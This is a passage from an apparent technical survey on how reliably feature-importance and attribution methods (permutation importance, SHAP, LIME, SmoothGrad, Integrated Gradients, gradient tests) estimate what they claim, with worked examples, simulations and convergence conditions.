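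A harder simulation had 1,000 cases and 200 features in five independent groups of 40, with correlations of 0.8 within each group. The response was linear in one feature from each group. The Sobol-MDA ranked these five features highest in 90% of runs, the Ishwaran–Kogalur version in 33%, and the Breiman–Cutler version in none. The refitting method of Williamson and colleagues also never ranked them highest, although it estimates the same quantity as the Sobol-MDA. Bénard and colleagues say this is because it repeatedly splits the data, which makes its estimates too variable with so few cases. All these scores have suitable limits in this problem, so the differences come entirely from finite-sample error.

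They also repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring feature from real data sets, refitting the forest and recomputing the scores each time. On data about HIV and ozone, forests kept more of their accuracy when features were ranked by Sobol-MDA. On a prostate data set, Sobol-MDA brought no significant gain over ordinary MDA.

### Bias and sampling error

The convergence theorem does not bound the distance between a score and its limit in a given sample. Ramosaj and Pauly (2019), in *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models*, study the average error of the Breiman–Cutler version. They assume independent features, a bounded regression function, a consistent forest, trees trained on cases drawn without replacement, and shuffles that leave no case with its original value. Under these assumptions, the expected score of a feature that m does not use is exactly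 zero for any sample size and number of trees. The expected score of a feature that m uses converges to E[(m(X) − m(X′))²].

With independent features, the expected permutation importance of an irrelevant feature is exactly zero even if the trees have fitted noise by splitting on it, whereas its MDI can then be positive. Shuffling the feature leaves the distribution of the out-of-bag cases unchanged, so a tree trained without those cases has the same expected error before and after the shuffle, including any error from splitting on noise.

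Individual scores can still be far from zero. In Ramosaj and Pauly's simulations, five of the ten features mattered. With samples of 50 and a noise variance larger than the signal variance, the scores did not clearly separate these five from the rest. The separation was much clearer with samples of 1,000.

For a confidence interval, an analyst also needs the distribution of the score. Föge, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *A Central Limit Theorem for the Permutation Importance Measure*, proved the first such theorem for MDA. It states that

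(score − 2Var(mⱼ(Xⱼ))) / standard deviation

approaches a standard normal distribution for the Breiman–Cutler version. The variance has one part that shrinks as the sample grows and another that shrinks as the forest gains trees. Earlier work had proposed confidence intervals that took this normality for granted on the basis of simulations.

Föge and colleagues assume that m is additive and bounded, the features are independent and uniform, and the noise is bounded. They keep the restriction on shuffles, choose the number of trees at random, and require the sufficient impurity decrease condition, again with constant λ.

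The most restrictive condition limits the number of out-of-bag cases. The individual trees' errors must be negligible next to the sampling error of the score, so the number of trees multiplied by the number of out-of-bag cases per tree must grow more slowly than a power of aₙ that depends on λ. For λ = 0.1 the exponent is about 0.13, and a million raised to that exponent is only about 6. A standard forest has hundreds of trees and leaves out about a third of the sample for each. Föge and colleagues acknowledge that the usual subsample sizes do not meet their condition.

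Their simulations are more encouraging. Each run used 2,500 cases, 500 trees and subsamples of two thirds of the cases. They compared the scores from 1,000 runs with a normal distribution. The fit was good for an additive function and for two functions with interactions, but poor for one containing three products of features. Allowing arbitrary shuffles made little difference. Replacing the bounded noise with Gaussian noise worsened the fit for one of the functions with interactions.

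The theorem excludes features whose true importance is zero, so it cannot be used to test whether a feature is irrelevant. It also covers only independent features and additive functions, for which all the population scores coincide. There is no comparable result for MDA when features are correlated and interact, which is where the choice of estimand matters most.

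## Shapley values as estimates

Impurity and permutation scores describe a feature's role in a whole population. To explain a single prediction, analysts most often use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Shapley effects divide explained variance among features, and SHAP applies the same rule to one case's prediction.

### The formula and its axioms

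A value function v gives a number v(S) for every set S of features. In SHAP, v(S) stands for the model's prediction when the user knows only the features in S. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [k!(p − k − 1)!/p!] · [v(S and j) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of other features and k is the size of S. It is the average change in v when feature j joins the features before it, over all possible orders.

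Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with the following four properties, as stated in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026):

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all features) − v(no features), so the attribution is complete.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of the others get equal values.
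- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: the values for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their values.

The proof of uniqueness uses the fact that every value function is a constant plus a sum of terms, each of which adds a fixed amount when S contains all the features in some set T. For a single term, the features outside T are null players and get nothing, while those inside T are interchangeable and must get equal shares of the amount. By linearity, each feature's total is the sum of its shares across the terms.

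The axioms fix a unique answer only after the analyst has chosen a value function v, and they describe v, not the model f. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ with independent features that each equal 1 or 2. Suppose X₁ equals 2 in 10% of cases and X₂ equals 2 in 60%. At the point (2, 2), the attributions are 0.9 and 0.4, although f treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues see no fault in this, because a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual prediction.

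The SHAP literature also has an axiom called "consistency", which requires that feature j's attribution not fall if the model changes so that j adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. This monotonicity condition compares two models and involves no sample, so it is unrelated to statistical consistency.

### Two answers for one prediction

The interventional value function fixes the features in S at the case's values and draws the others from the population, ignoring their links to S:

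v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The conditional value function draws the other features only from cases that match on S:

v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S].

Take f(x) = x₁ at the point (2, 2), where the features are jointly Gaussian with zero means, unit variances and correlation 0.9. The interventional and conditional value functions differ only when only X₂ is known. The interventional version treats X₂ as uninformative about X₁, so the expected prediction is 0, whereas under the conditional version it is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

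| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 2 | 2 |
| X₂ | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Each feature comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other. The interventional attributions are

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0,

and the conditional ones are

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.8) = 1.1 and φ₂ = ½(1.8 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.9.

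Each pair adds up to the prediction of 2 and satisfies all four axioms for its own v. There are other options too, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, cites a catalogue of four different "Shapley values" for explaining a model.

### The case for each value function

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number entered into the program. The entered number is a cause of the program's output, whatever causes real income, and changing it leaves the other inputs unchanged. The interventional version describes this kind of change. Under the conditional version, a feature can receive a nonzero attribution even if the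 model does not use it, as X₂ did with 0.9.

The main objection to interventional attributions is that they depend on the model's output for inputs that never occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* contrasts Janzing and colleagues with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. The earlier functions x₁, x₂ and 100x₁ − 99x₂, which agree on all real data when the two features are always equal, are an extreme case. At (2, 2), their interventional attributions are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (200, −198), whereas the conditional attributions are (1, 1) for all three. Conditional attributions depend on the model only where data occur, so observed data can identify them. For the same reason, an auditor cannot use them to determine which of the two inputs the model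 uses.

The loan and gene experiments by Chen and colleagues support each version for its own purpose, but less strongly than they first appear to. In the loan test, resetting a feature to its mean changes a linear model's output by exactly the size of the feature's interventional attribution, so ranking features by that attribution was almost guaranteed to do well. In the gene test, the conditional version had an advantage partly because the sparse model had dropped correlated genes. When Chen and colleagues tried an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, its interventional attributions also spread credit over those genes.

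Conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst includes. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the explanation of a model that did not use it, the importance of the other features fell. They suggest that this dependence could help reveal a model that relies on proxies for an excluded sensitive feature, but note that a simple correlation analysis can do so too.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another value function, which accounts for how changing one feature in the real world affects the others. If X₂ causes X₁ in the running example, setting X₂ to 2 raises X₁ to 1.8 on average, and the attributions are (1.1, 0.9). If X₁ causes X₂, the attributions are (2, 0). The analyst has to know the direction of causation in advance.

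*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) treats interventional and conditional Shapley values as different estimands, neither of them better in general. This seems right, because the choice depends on the user's question.

### Monte Carlo error for a fixed model

An attribution can be wrong for three reasons even after the analyst has chosen v. Software usually evaluates only a sample of the 2ᵖ sets of features, which causes Monte Carlo error. The conditional version also requires estimates of how the features depend on each other, and these can be wrong. If the target is the regression function m, the fitted model's error also affects the attribution.

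With 30 features there are about a billion sets. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's algorithms, estimates the Shapley values from a sample of these sets. It runs a weighted linear regression of v(S) on indicators for the features in S, whose coefficients would equal the Shapley values if every set were included. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that the leading error has the same form for many such algorithms. Each algorithm relies, explicitly or implicitly, on a simpler function that approximates v. The algorithm's mean squared error is roughly the variance of the suitably weighted errors in that approximation, divided by the number of sampled sets. A better approximation of v therefore reduces the mean squared error without more calls to the model.

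Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, reduce the error by discarding a part of v that has no effect on the answer. For two features, the formula is

φ₁ = ½[v(both) − v(none)] + ½[v(X₁) − v(X₂)],

so each bracket compares a set with its complement. With more features, too, the Shapley values depend only on such differences. Fumagalli and colleagues call half of each difference the odd part of v. The average of v over a set and its complement is the even part, and it cancels out. Programmers already knew that evaluating every sampled set together with its complement improves accuracy. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this pairing splits the regression into separate problems for the odd and even parts.

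Their algorithm, OddSHAP, works as follows.

1. Sample sets of features in complementary pairs and compute v for each.
2. Fit boosted decision trees to these values, and use them to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features.
3. Regress the odd part of v on the single features and these interactions, and compute the exact Shapley values of the fitted function.

The OddSHAP paper proves that the regression recovers the exact Shapley values when it includes all 2ᵖ feature sets. In that paper, "consistent" means that OddSHAP's estimates converge to those values as the number of evaluated sets approaches 2ᵖ, with the model and data fixed.

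In a benchmark of eleven methods on eight value functions, with about 100 sampled sets per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank. On crime data with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, against 0.56 for the next best method. A method that assumes no interactions among five or more features was more accurate than OddSHAP on cancer data but much less accurate on a language network and an image network. For the tabular data, the benchmark averaged v over only 50 background cases and treated this average as the truth, so the reported errors exclude any error from using 50 cases to represent the population.

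More sampling does not correct a mismatch between the stated and computed value functions. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines v with conditional distributions but fills in the missing features from their marginal distribution. The paper correctly states that this does not affect the algorithm's convergence, but in the running example the algorithm would converge to (2, 0) instead of (1.1, 0.9).

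### Estimated distributions and TreeSHAP

In the running example with correlation ρ, the conditional attributions are 2 − ρ and ρ. An analyst who estimates the correlation as 0.8 instead of 0.9 reports (1.2, 0.8), however many sets the software evaluates. Averaging over the training cases that match on S avoids modeling the distribution, but with continuous features there are usually no exact matches apart from the case itself. Analysts therefore assume a Gaussian distribution or use a more flexible model, either of which can be wrong.

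TreeSHAP can compute Shapley values without sampling feature sets. Its path-based version obtains v(S) by sending the case down each tree. At a split on a feature in S, the case follows the branch that matches its value. At any other split, it follows both branches, and the algorithm weights each branch by the share of the node's training cases that went there. These shares depend on the splits higher up the path, which may involve features outside S and may omit features in S, so the weights need not equal the conditional probabilities given the case's values for the features in S.

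Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coin flips that agree in 90% of cases, and consider f(x) = x₁ at (1, 1). One tree splits only on x₁. Another splits on x₂ first and then on x₁ in both branches. Both compute f exactly. When only X₂ is known, the first tree does not use X₂ and gives equal weight to the predictions 0 and 1, so v is 0.5. The second tree sends the case to a node where 90% of the training cases have x₁ = 1, so v is 0.9.

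The first tree's attributions are (0.5, 0), the interventional values, and the second tree's are (0.3, 0.2), the conditional values. A forest with equal numbers of each tree gives (0.4, 0.1), which matches neither. If the features were independent, both trees would give (0.5, 0). According to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional version by default but still offer the path-based one.

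### From the fitted model to the regression function

Conditional attributions are better behaved than slopes when the target is m rather than the fitted model f. Let δ be the root-mean-square distance between f and m. If the conditional distributions are known exactly, each feature's attributions for f and m also differ by at most δ in root mean square. This is because the two value functions differ by a conditional average of f − m, and neither this averaging nor taking the difference between two successive averages can increase the mean square. Predictive consistency therefore makes conditional attributions consistent on average over the population.

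Interventional attributions need a further assumption because, like permutation scores, they evaluate f at artificial cases. If the density of these cases is at most C times the density of real cases, the attributions differ by at most 2√C · δ, but no finite C exists when two features are always equal.

The strongest positive result for interventional SHAP concerns additive models, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). Adding feature j to any set replaces the average of fⱼ with its value for the case, so the change in v is always

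fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

This is also the Shapley value, because every order of adding the features gives the same change. SHAP therefore recovers each component exactly, up to centring, however strongly the features depend on each other. Centring is unavoidable because adding 5 to f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ changes no prediction. For f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂² in the running example, the attributions at (2, 2) are 4 and 4 − 1 = 3. A plot of a feature's attributions against its values shows the shape of that feature's component.

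The result describes f. Recovering the components of m also requires a consistent model and enough support. The 2014 consistency theorem for forests assumes an additive m and independent uniform features, so C is 1. Under its conditions, a forest's interventional attributions converge on average to the centred components of m, even if the forest is not additive. The mean squared attribution for feature j converges to Var(mⱼ(Xⱼ)), which is also the limit of MDI for shallow enough trees.

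### Confidence intervals for average SHAP values

Software often ranks features by the average absolute size or average square of their SHAP values. Whitehouse and colleagues developed confidence intervals for these summaries. Their estimand is

θ = E[|φⱼ(X)|^q],

where φⱼ is the interventional attribution for m itself, and q is usually 1 or 2. In the running example φ₁(X) = X₁, so X₁ has a mean absolute value of about 0.80 and a mean square of 1, while both are zero for X₂.

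Averaging the powers of estimated attributions gives a valid interval only if their error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is generally impossible. Whitehouse and colleagues add one correction for the error in the estimated attributions and another for the error in the estimated m. The second multiplies the residuals Y − f(X) by weights that depend on how much more or less common a combination of features is in the data than it would be if the features were independent. The calculation averages over pairs of cases, taking the known features from one case and the missing ones from the other.

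For q of 2 or more, the estimated attributions must converge faster than n^(−1/4). Several products of errors must also shrink faster than n^(−1/2), including the error in m multiplied by the error in the weights, and a product involving the error in m at artificial cases. All the estimates must come from data not used for the final average.

The mean absolute value is harder because |φ| has a kink at zero, where the attributions of an irrelevant feature lie. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| · tanh(β|φ|), which approaches |φ| as β grows. If the density of |φ| is bounded near zero, β must grow faster than n^(1/4) but slower than √n. The attributions must then converge faster than n^(−3/8), which is about 0.03 with 10,000 cases, compared with 0.1 for n^(−1/4).

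As with LOCO, the normal approximation fails for a feature with no effect. Setting a minimum for the estimated variance keeps the interval valid but can make it too wide.

Whitehouse and colleagues measured the error of the estimated attributions in simulations but did not report how often the intervals covered the true values. With five correlated Gaussian features, the mean squared error of the corrected method fell from 0.68 with 500 cases to 0.14 with 20,000. The error of an uncorrected version fell from 1.75 to 0.29, but that version used only half the data for each step, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the correction.

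The simulations do not examine near-collinearity either, and the theorem excludes even much weaker dependence because it requires the density ratio behind the weights to have a finite moment of order slightly above two. For two jointly Gaussian features, this condition fails once the correlation reaches ½ in absolute value, so the running example is well outside the range the theorem covers.

### Confidence intervals for conditional Shapley importance

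Gnasso's estimand is the Shapley value of

V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S))²],

where v is the conditional value function. This equals the feature's Shapley effect before division by a variance, with the model's prediction as the response, so for f(x) = x₁ in the running example the scores are again 0.595 and 0.405.

The method estimates v(S) by drawing the missing features from a fitted copula, which models how the features depend on each other apart from their individual distributions. Squaring the error of an average over B draws would give a result too large by the conditional variance divided by B. Gnasso removes this bias by splitting the draws in half and multiplying the errors of the two halves. The method also uses cross-fitting.

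The theorem assumes that the estimated copula converges faster than n^(−1/4), as must the fitted model unless it is treated as fixed. It also requires the score to have positive variance and the feature density to be bounded away from zero on a bounded region. The score is then approximately normal, and the usual 95% interval has the right coverage in large samples.

In simulations with 500 cases, a fixed linear model and five independent Gaussian features, the intervals covered the true scores in 91–96% of 100 runs. Gnasso then correlated the first two features, whose coefficients were 2 and 1, and ran the simulation 60 times at each level of correlation.

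| Correlation | Coverage for X₁ | Coverage for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

With so few runs, differences of a few percentage points may be chance, but the decline at high correlation is too large for that. In a separate set of 50 runs at correlation 0.9, coverage for X₁ fell as the sample grew, from 76% with 500 cases to 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. The reported standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, while the actual spread of the estimates fell only from 0.51 to 0.46. Gnasso describes the estimator as still consistent because its average error approached zero, but consistency also requires the spread to approach zero, and these simulations do not show this.

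A wrong copula also reduces coverage. When Gnasso fitted a Gaussian copula to two features that were most strongly dependent at low values, coverage fell to 80% for one and 88% for the other. Gnasso bounds the resulting bias by a multiple of the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the true copula is from the closest one in the assumed class.

Gnasso also compared conditional and interventional scores for f(x) = 2x₁ + x₃, which omits X₂, a feature that had correlation 0.8 with X₁. The conditional score of X₂ is 1.28, and its interval excluded zero in all 60 runs. The interventional score is zero, and its interval excluded zero in 5% of runs. A significant conditional score is evidence that a feature carries information about the prediction, but not that the model uses it. In Gnasso's analysis of 800 concrete samples, all eight features had significant conditional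 scores for a boosted-tree model of strength, but this does not show that the model uses all eight.

When features have correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends giving them a single group score or estimating the standard error with a bootstrap. No variance estimate has yet been proven valid in this setting.

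## What local surrogates and gradients recover from a deep network

Shapley values compare a prediction with averages over a whole population, while local surrogates and gradients use the model's behaviour near a single case. A local surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, fitted to the network's predictions around that case. A gradient gives the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature at the case itself. Both describe the fitted network, but not necessarily the regression function m.

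### LIME as a weighted regression

The best-known local surrogate is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. For tables of numbers, the default version works as follows.

1. Divide each feature into four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training cases.
2. Create 5,000 artificial cases. For each feature, pick a range at random and draw a value inside it, independently of the other features.
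3. Run the model on every artificial case.
4. Give each artificial case a weight that falls with the number of features whose range differs from that of the case being explained. A parameter called the bandwidth controls how fast it falls.
5. Regress the predictions on yes-or-no indicators, one per feature, of whether the artificial case falls in the same range as the explained case. The coefficients are the explanation.

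A positive coefficient for income means that predictions tend to be higher when income is in the applicant's range than when it is outside it.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what these coefficients converge to as the number of artificial cases grows. They simplified the algorithm by drawing the artificial cases from a Gaussian distribution and letting the weights fall smoothly with distance. For a linear model with slope aⱼ in feature j, their limit is equivalent to

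aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the case's range − average of xⱼ outside it),

where both averages use the weights. The coefficient is proportional to the model's partial derivative, so a feature that the model does not use gets zero. The second factor varies between features, however. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, the coefficients in one experiment were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep.

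The second factor can also be zero. Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution, so its ranges meet at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and the explained case has the value 0.6. After weighting, the artificial values are normal, with a mean between 0 and 0.6 that moves towards 0 as the bandwidth increases. At a bandwidth of 0.88 the mean is 0.34, the middle of the case's range. The averages inside and outside the range are then equal, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope. In the experiment with 10x₁ − 10x₂, reducing the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 removed x₂ from the explanation.

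Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, then analysed the default algorithm without its small penalty, which makes almost no difference at the usual settings. They prove that the coefficients converge for any bounded model. For a linear model, the bandwidth no longer matters, but the number of ranges does. The second factor is now the mean of the case's own range minus the average of the other ranges' means. For example, if a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the case has the value 1, four ranges give a factor of 3.33, because the case's range has mean 2.5 and the others average −0.83. With five ranges, the case lies in the central one and the factor is zero. In an experiment with ten features, changing from four ranges to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

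For nonlinear models the bandwidth still matters, and in a model of wine data one coefficient changed sign as the bandwidth varied. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth as √(0.75p) for p features, which is so large that even an artificial case that falls outside the explained case's range on every feature gets a weight of exp(−2/3), about half the maximum. Default LIME is therefore barely local. Its coefficient for a feature is close to the average prediction with that feature inside the case's range minus the average prediction with it outside, which is a reasonable estimand but not a slope. Two cases that share all their ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ.

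### Averaging slopes over noisy copies

Without the ranges, LIME is much more closely linked to gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) compares SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over noisy copies of the case, with a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the case and fits an unweighted, unpenalized linear regression to the model's predictions. The two methods have the same expected explanation if they use the same noise.

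With one feature, the proof takes two steps. Let a be a noisy copy of x with standard deviation σ. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by σ². Integration by parts against the Gaussian density, a result known as Stein's lemma, gives

E[f′(a)] = E[(a − x)f(a)]/σ²,

and the right-hand side is the same covariance divided by σ². The argument extends to any number of features.

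SmoothGrad and the regression both estimate the average slope over the noise around a point, which can differ from the slope at the point itself. For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, the slope is 0, but with σ = 1 both methods converge to 3. Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but Stein's lemma does not hold for functions with jumps. A forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad gives zero, while the regression slope still reflects the rise in predictions from one box to the next.

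Averaging also helps with consistency, because the covariance formula uses the model's predictions and not its derivatives. If the predictions are within ε of m everywhere, the averaged slopes of the model and of m differ by at most ε/σ. In the earlier oscillating model, ε was 0.01 and the slope at zero was off by 100. With σ = 0.1, the averaged slope is off by at most 0.1. But the predictions also have to be accurate for the noisy copies, and independent noise creates combinations of features that may never occur in the data. For the functions x₁, x₂ and 100x₁ − 99x₂, which agree whenever the two features are equal, SmoothGrad returns each function's original gradient.

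Both methods also have Monte Carlo error. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of noisy copies SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Their bound for the regression has an additional factor of p and increases sharply as σ shrinks. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer copies than the bounds require, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

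A gradient can be zero even when a feature has had a large effect. Suppose that a model's output rises with x until x = 1 and is constant after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although lowering x to 0 would reduce the output by 1. Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a reference input b, called the baseline, to the case x. The attribution of feature j is

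(xⱼ − bⱼ) × the average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line.

In the example with b = 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(b). To see this, let α run from 0 to 1 and move along the line b + α(x − b). By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

(x₁ − b₁)∂f/∂x₁ + … + (xₚ − bₚ)∂f/∂xₚ.

Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 shows that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(b). *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general definition that averages the attributions over baselines drawn from a distribution. These averages sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baselines, so the attribution is complete.

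The sum property fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. For example, the model f(x) = x₁x₂ outputs 2 at the point (2, 1) and 0 at all three baselines in the table.

| Baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

A feature already at its baseline value gets no credit, so changing the baseline can reverse the ranking. Each row is a correct answer to a different question about the same model.

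What a baseline of zero means depends on how the data are coded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for recognising handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other takes the same values shifted to run from −1 to 0, with an adjustment that keeps every prediction the same. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different attributions for the two networks, because zero is black in the first coding and white in the second. The attributions agreed when the baseline was a black image in both codings.

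For additive models, each attribution is simply the change in that feature's own component between the baseline and the case. In general, though, accurate predictions do not ensure accurate attributions. Suppose that the fitted model is

m(x) + (1/n) sin(n²(x₁ − x₂)),

the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 1). The two features are equal along the whole line, where the added term has slopes n and −n. With n = 100, every prediction is within 0.01 of m and the attributions have the correct total, but one is too high by 100 and the other too low by 100.

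*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) concludes that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficient for a patch of pixels resembles the sum of those pixels' Integrated Gradients.

### Gradients of class scores

A network that sorts cases into classes first computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, s_C into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_C)).

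Software often explains a classification with the gradient of the winning class's logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this gradient can take any value without changing the probabilities. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and each term of its denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities and the training loss therefore stay the same for every input, but each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g.

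Suppose a two-class network has logits (x₁, 0). The first logit has gradient (1, 0). Adding 5x₂ to both logits gives (x₁ + 5x₂, 5x₂), and the gradient of the first becomes (1, 5). An analyst using this gradient would rank x₂ far above x₁, although x₂ affects neither probability. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when applied to a logit. With a baseline of zero, the attributions at (1, 1) change from (1, 0) to (1, 5).

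The two networks have the same loss on any data set, so more data cannot determine which logit gradient is right. The probabilities do determine the difference between the two scores, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities and has gradient (1, 0) in both networks. The gradient of the first probability q is also the same in both. It equals (1, 0) multiplied by q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at x₁ = 0 and about 0.00005 at x₁ = 10, so it is close to zero when the network is confident, unlike the gradient of the score difference. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce such a pair of networks, with equal outputs near an input but very different logit gradients.

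Logit gradients often highlight recognisable objects, which is puzzling if they are arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that a logit can be interpreted as the log density of images of its class, up to a constant. Adding g to every logit changes these implied densities but not which class is more likely. They conjecture that ordinary training happens to make the densities resemble the real distribution of images. In experiments on small photographs from 100 classes, bringing the densities closer to the data made the gradients more structured and more explanatory, and moving them away had the opposite effect. The closer match reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. If the conjecture is right, a clear picture from a logit gradient may show what images of a class generally look like rather than what separates that class from the others.

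Analysts often check such pictures by deleting the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the logit falls, but this check has the same weakness. In the shifted network above, changing x₂ by one unit changes the first logit by 5 but doesn't change the probabilities, so the check would confirm the misleading ranking. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in the probabilities or in accuracy instead.

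### Maps that reproduce the input

Some methods alter the backpropagation step to obtain cleaner pictures. In a network whose units return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, ordinary backpropagation sends a signal back through a unit only if the unit's input was positive. Guided Backprop also requires the signal to be positive, so the result is generally not the gradient of the class score.

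Guided Backprop can produce a noisy copy of the input even when the network's weights are random. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of K units, and all its weights are independent standard normal draws. Unit k applies the input weights wₖ and contributes to the class score with weight vₖ, so the gradient of the score is the sum of vₖwₖ over the active units. A unit is active when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, so the input weights of active units tend to point in the direction of the input x. In the ordinary gradient, this tendency cancels out because vₖ is positive for some units and negative for others. Guided Backprop keeps only the terms with positive vₖ, so they add up to a multiple of x plus noise.

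The noise is about π√(p/K) times as large as the copy of the input. With 1,000 hidden units per pixel, this is about a tenth, and the map is a recognisable copy of the image. Choosing a different class changes the weights vₖ, which affects the map's overall brightness and the noise but not the picture. Because the network is untrained, the picture is no evidence of how the network computes its output. Tests with randomised weights are based on this idea.

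This calculation shows that a sharp map need not depend on the class, though it does not cover trained networks, whose weights are not independent draws. Not every check would detect this problem. In the experiment with two pixel codings, Guided Backprop passed because it gave identical maps for both networks, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline failed.

### When a network's slopes converge

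A network that predicts accurately also recovers the slopes of m if the second derivatives of both m and the network have a fixed bound. But much of the theory of trained networks covers only predictions. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (2026) lists recent proofs of consistency and convergence rates for networks trained by gradient descent, including very large ones. These rates bound the average squared error of the predictions, not the error in the slopes.

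One solution is to control the slopes during fitting. *Semi-Supervised Deep Sobolev Regression* (2024) penalises the size of the network's gradient and uses units that return the square of a positive input, so that slopes do not jump when a unit switches on. Under smoothness conditions, the paper obtains convergence rates for the regression function m and its gradient together. The network must be able to approximate both m and its derivatives, whereas ordinary prediction requires it to approximate only m.

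Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, use slopes to test whether a feature matters. Their estimand is

λⱼ = E[(∂m/∂xⱼ)²],

which they estimate by averaging the squared slope of the fitted network over the sample. In the running example with m(x) = x₁, it is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, whatever their correlation. A ranking based on λⱼ depends on the units, since measuring a length in metres instead of centimetres makes its score 10,000 times as large.

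If the feature has no effect, the estimate multiplied by a suitable power of n/log n approaches a known distribution, which is a mixture of chi-squares under mild further conditions. The analyst can then compute a p-value without refitting the network. The theorem requires the features to have a positive density on a cube and the number of hidden units to grow slightly more slowly than √n. It also limits the average squared size of the derivatives of m, up to the seventh order when there are ten features. The theorem assumes that the fitted network satisfies the same limit, and this assumption excludes the oscillating model.

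Horel and Giesecke's proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly between two limits. The proof requires a bound on how many distinguishable functions the networks can represent, and the bounds known for deeper networks were too weak. *A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks* (2022) develops a related test for genetic studies, also for networks with one hidden sigmoid layer.

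### When the selected inputs converge

Identifying which features m depends on is easier than estimating its slopes, and there are results on this for deep networks. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) proves that the following procedure selects exactly the right features with probability approaching one.

1. Fit the network with a penalty on the first layer. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to the length of the vector of weights that connect it to the first layer.
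2. Fit the network again, but divide each feature's penalty by a power of the length found in the first step. Features whose weights were close to zero now face a very large penalty and drop out.

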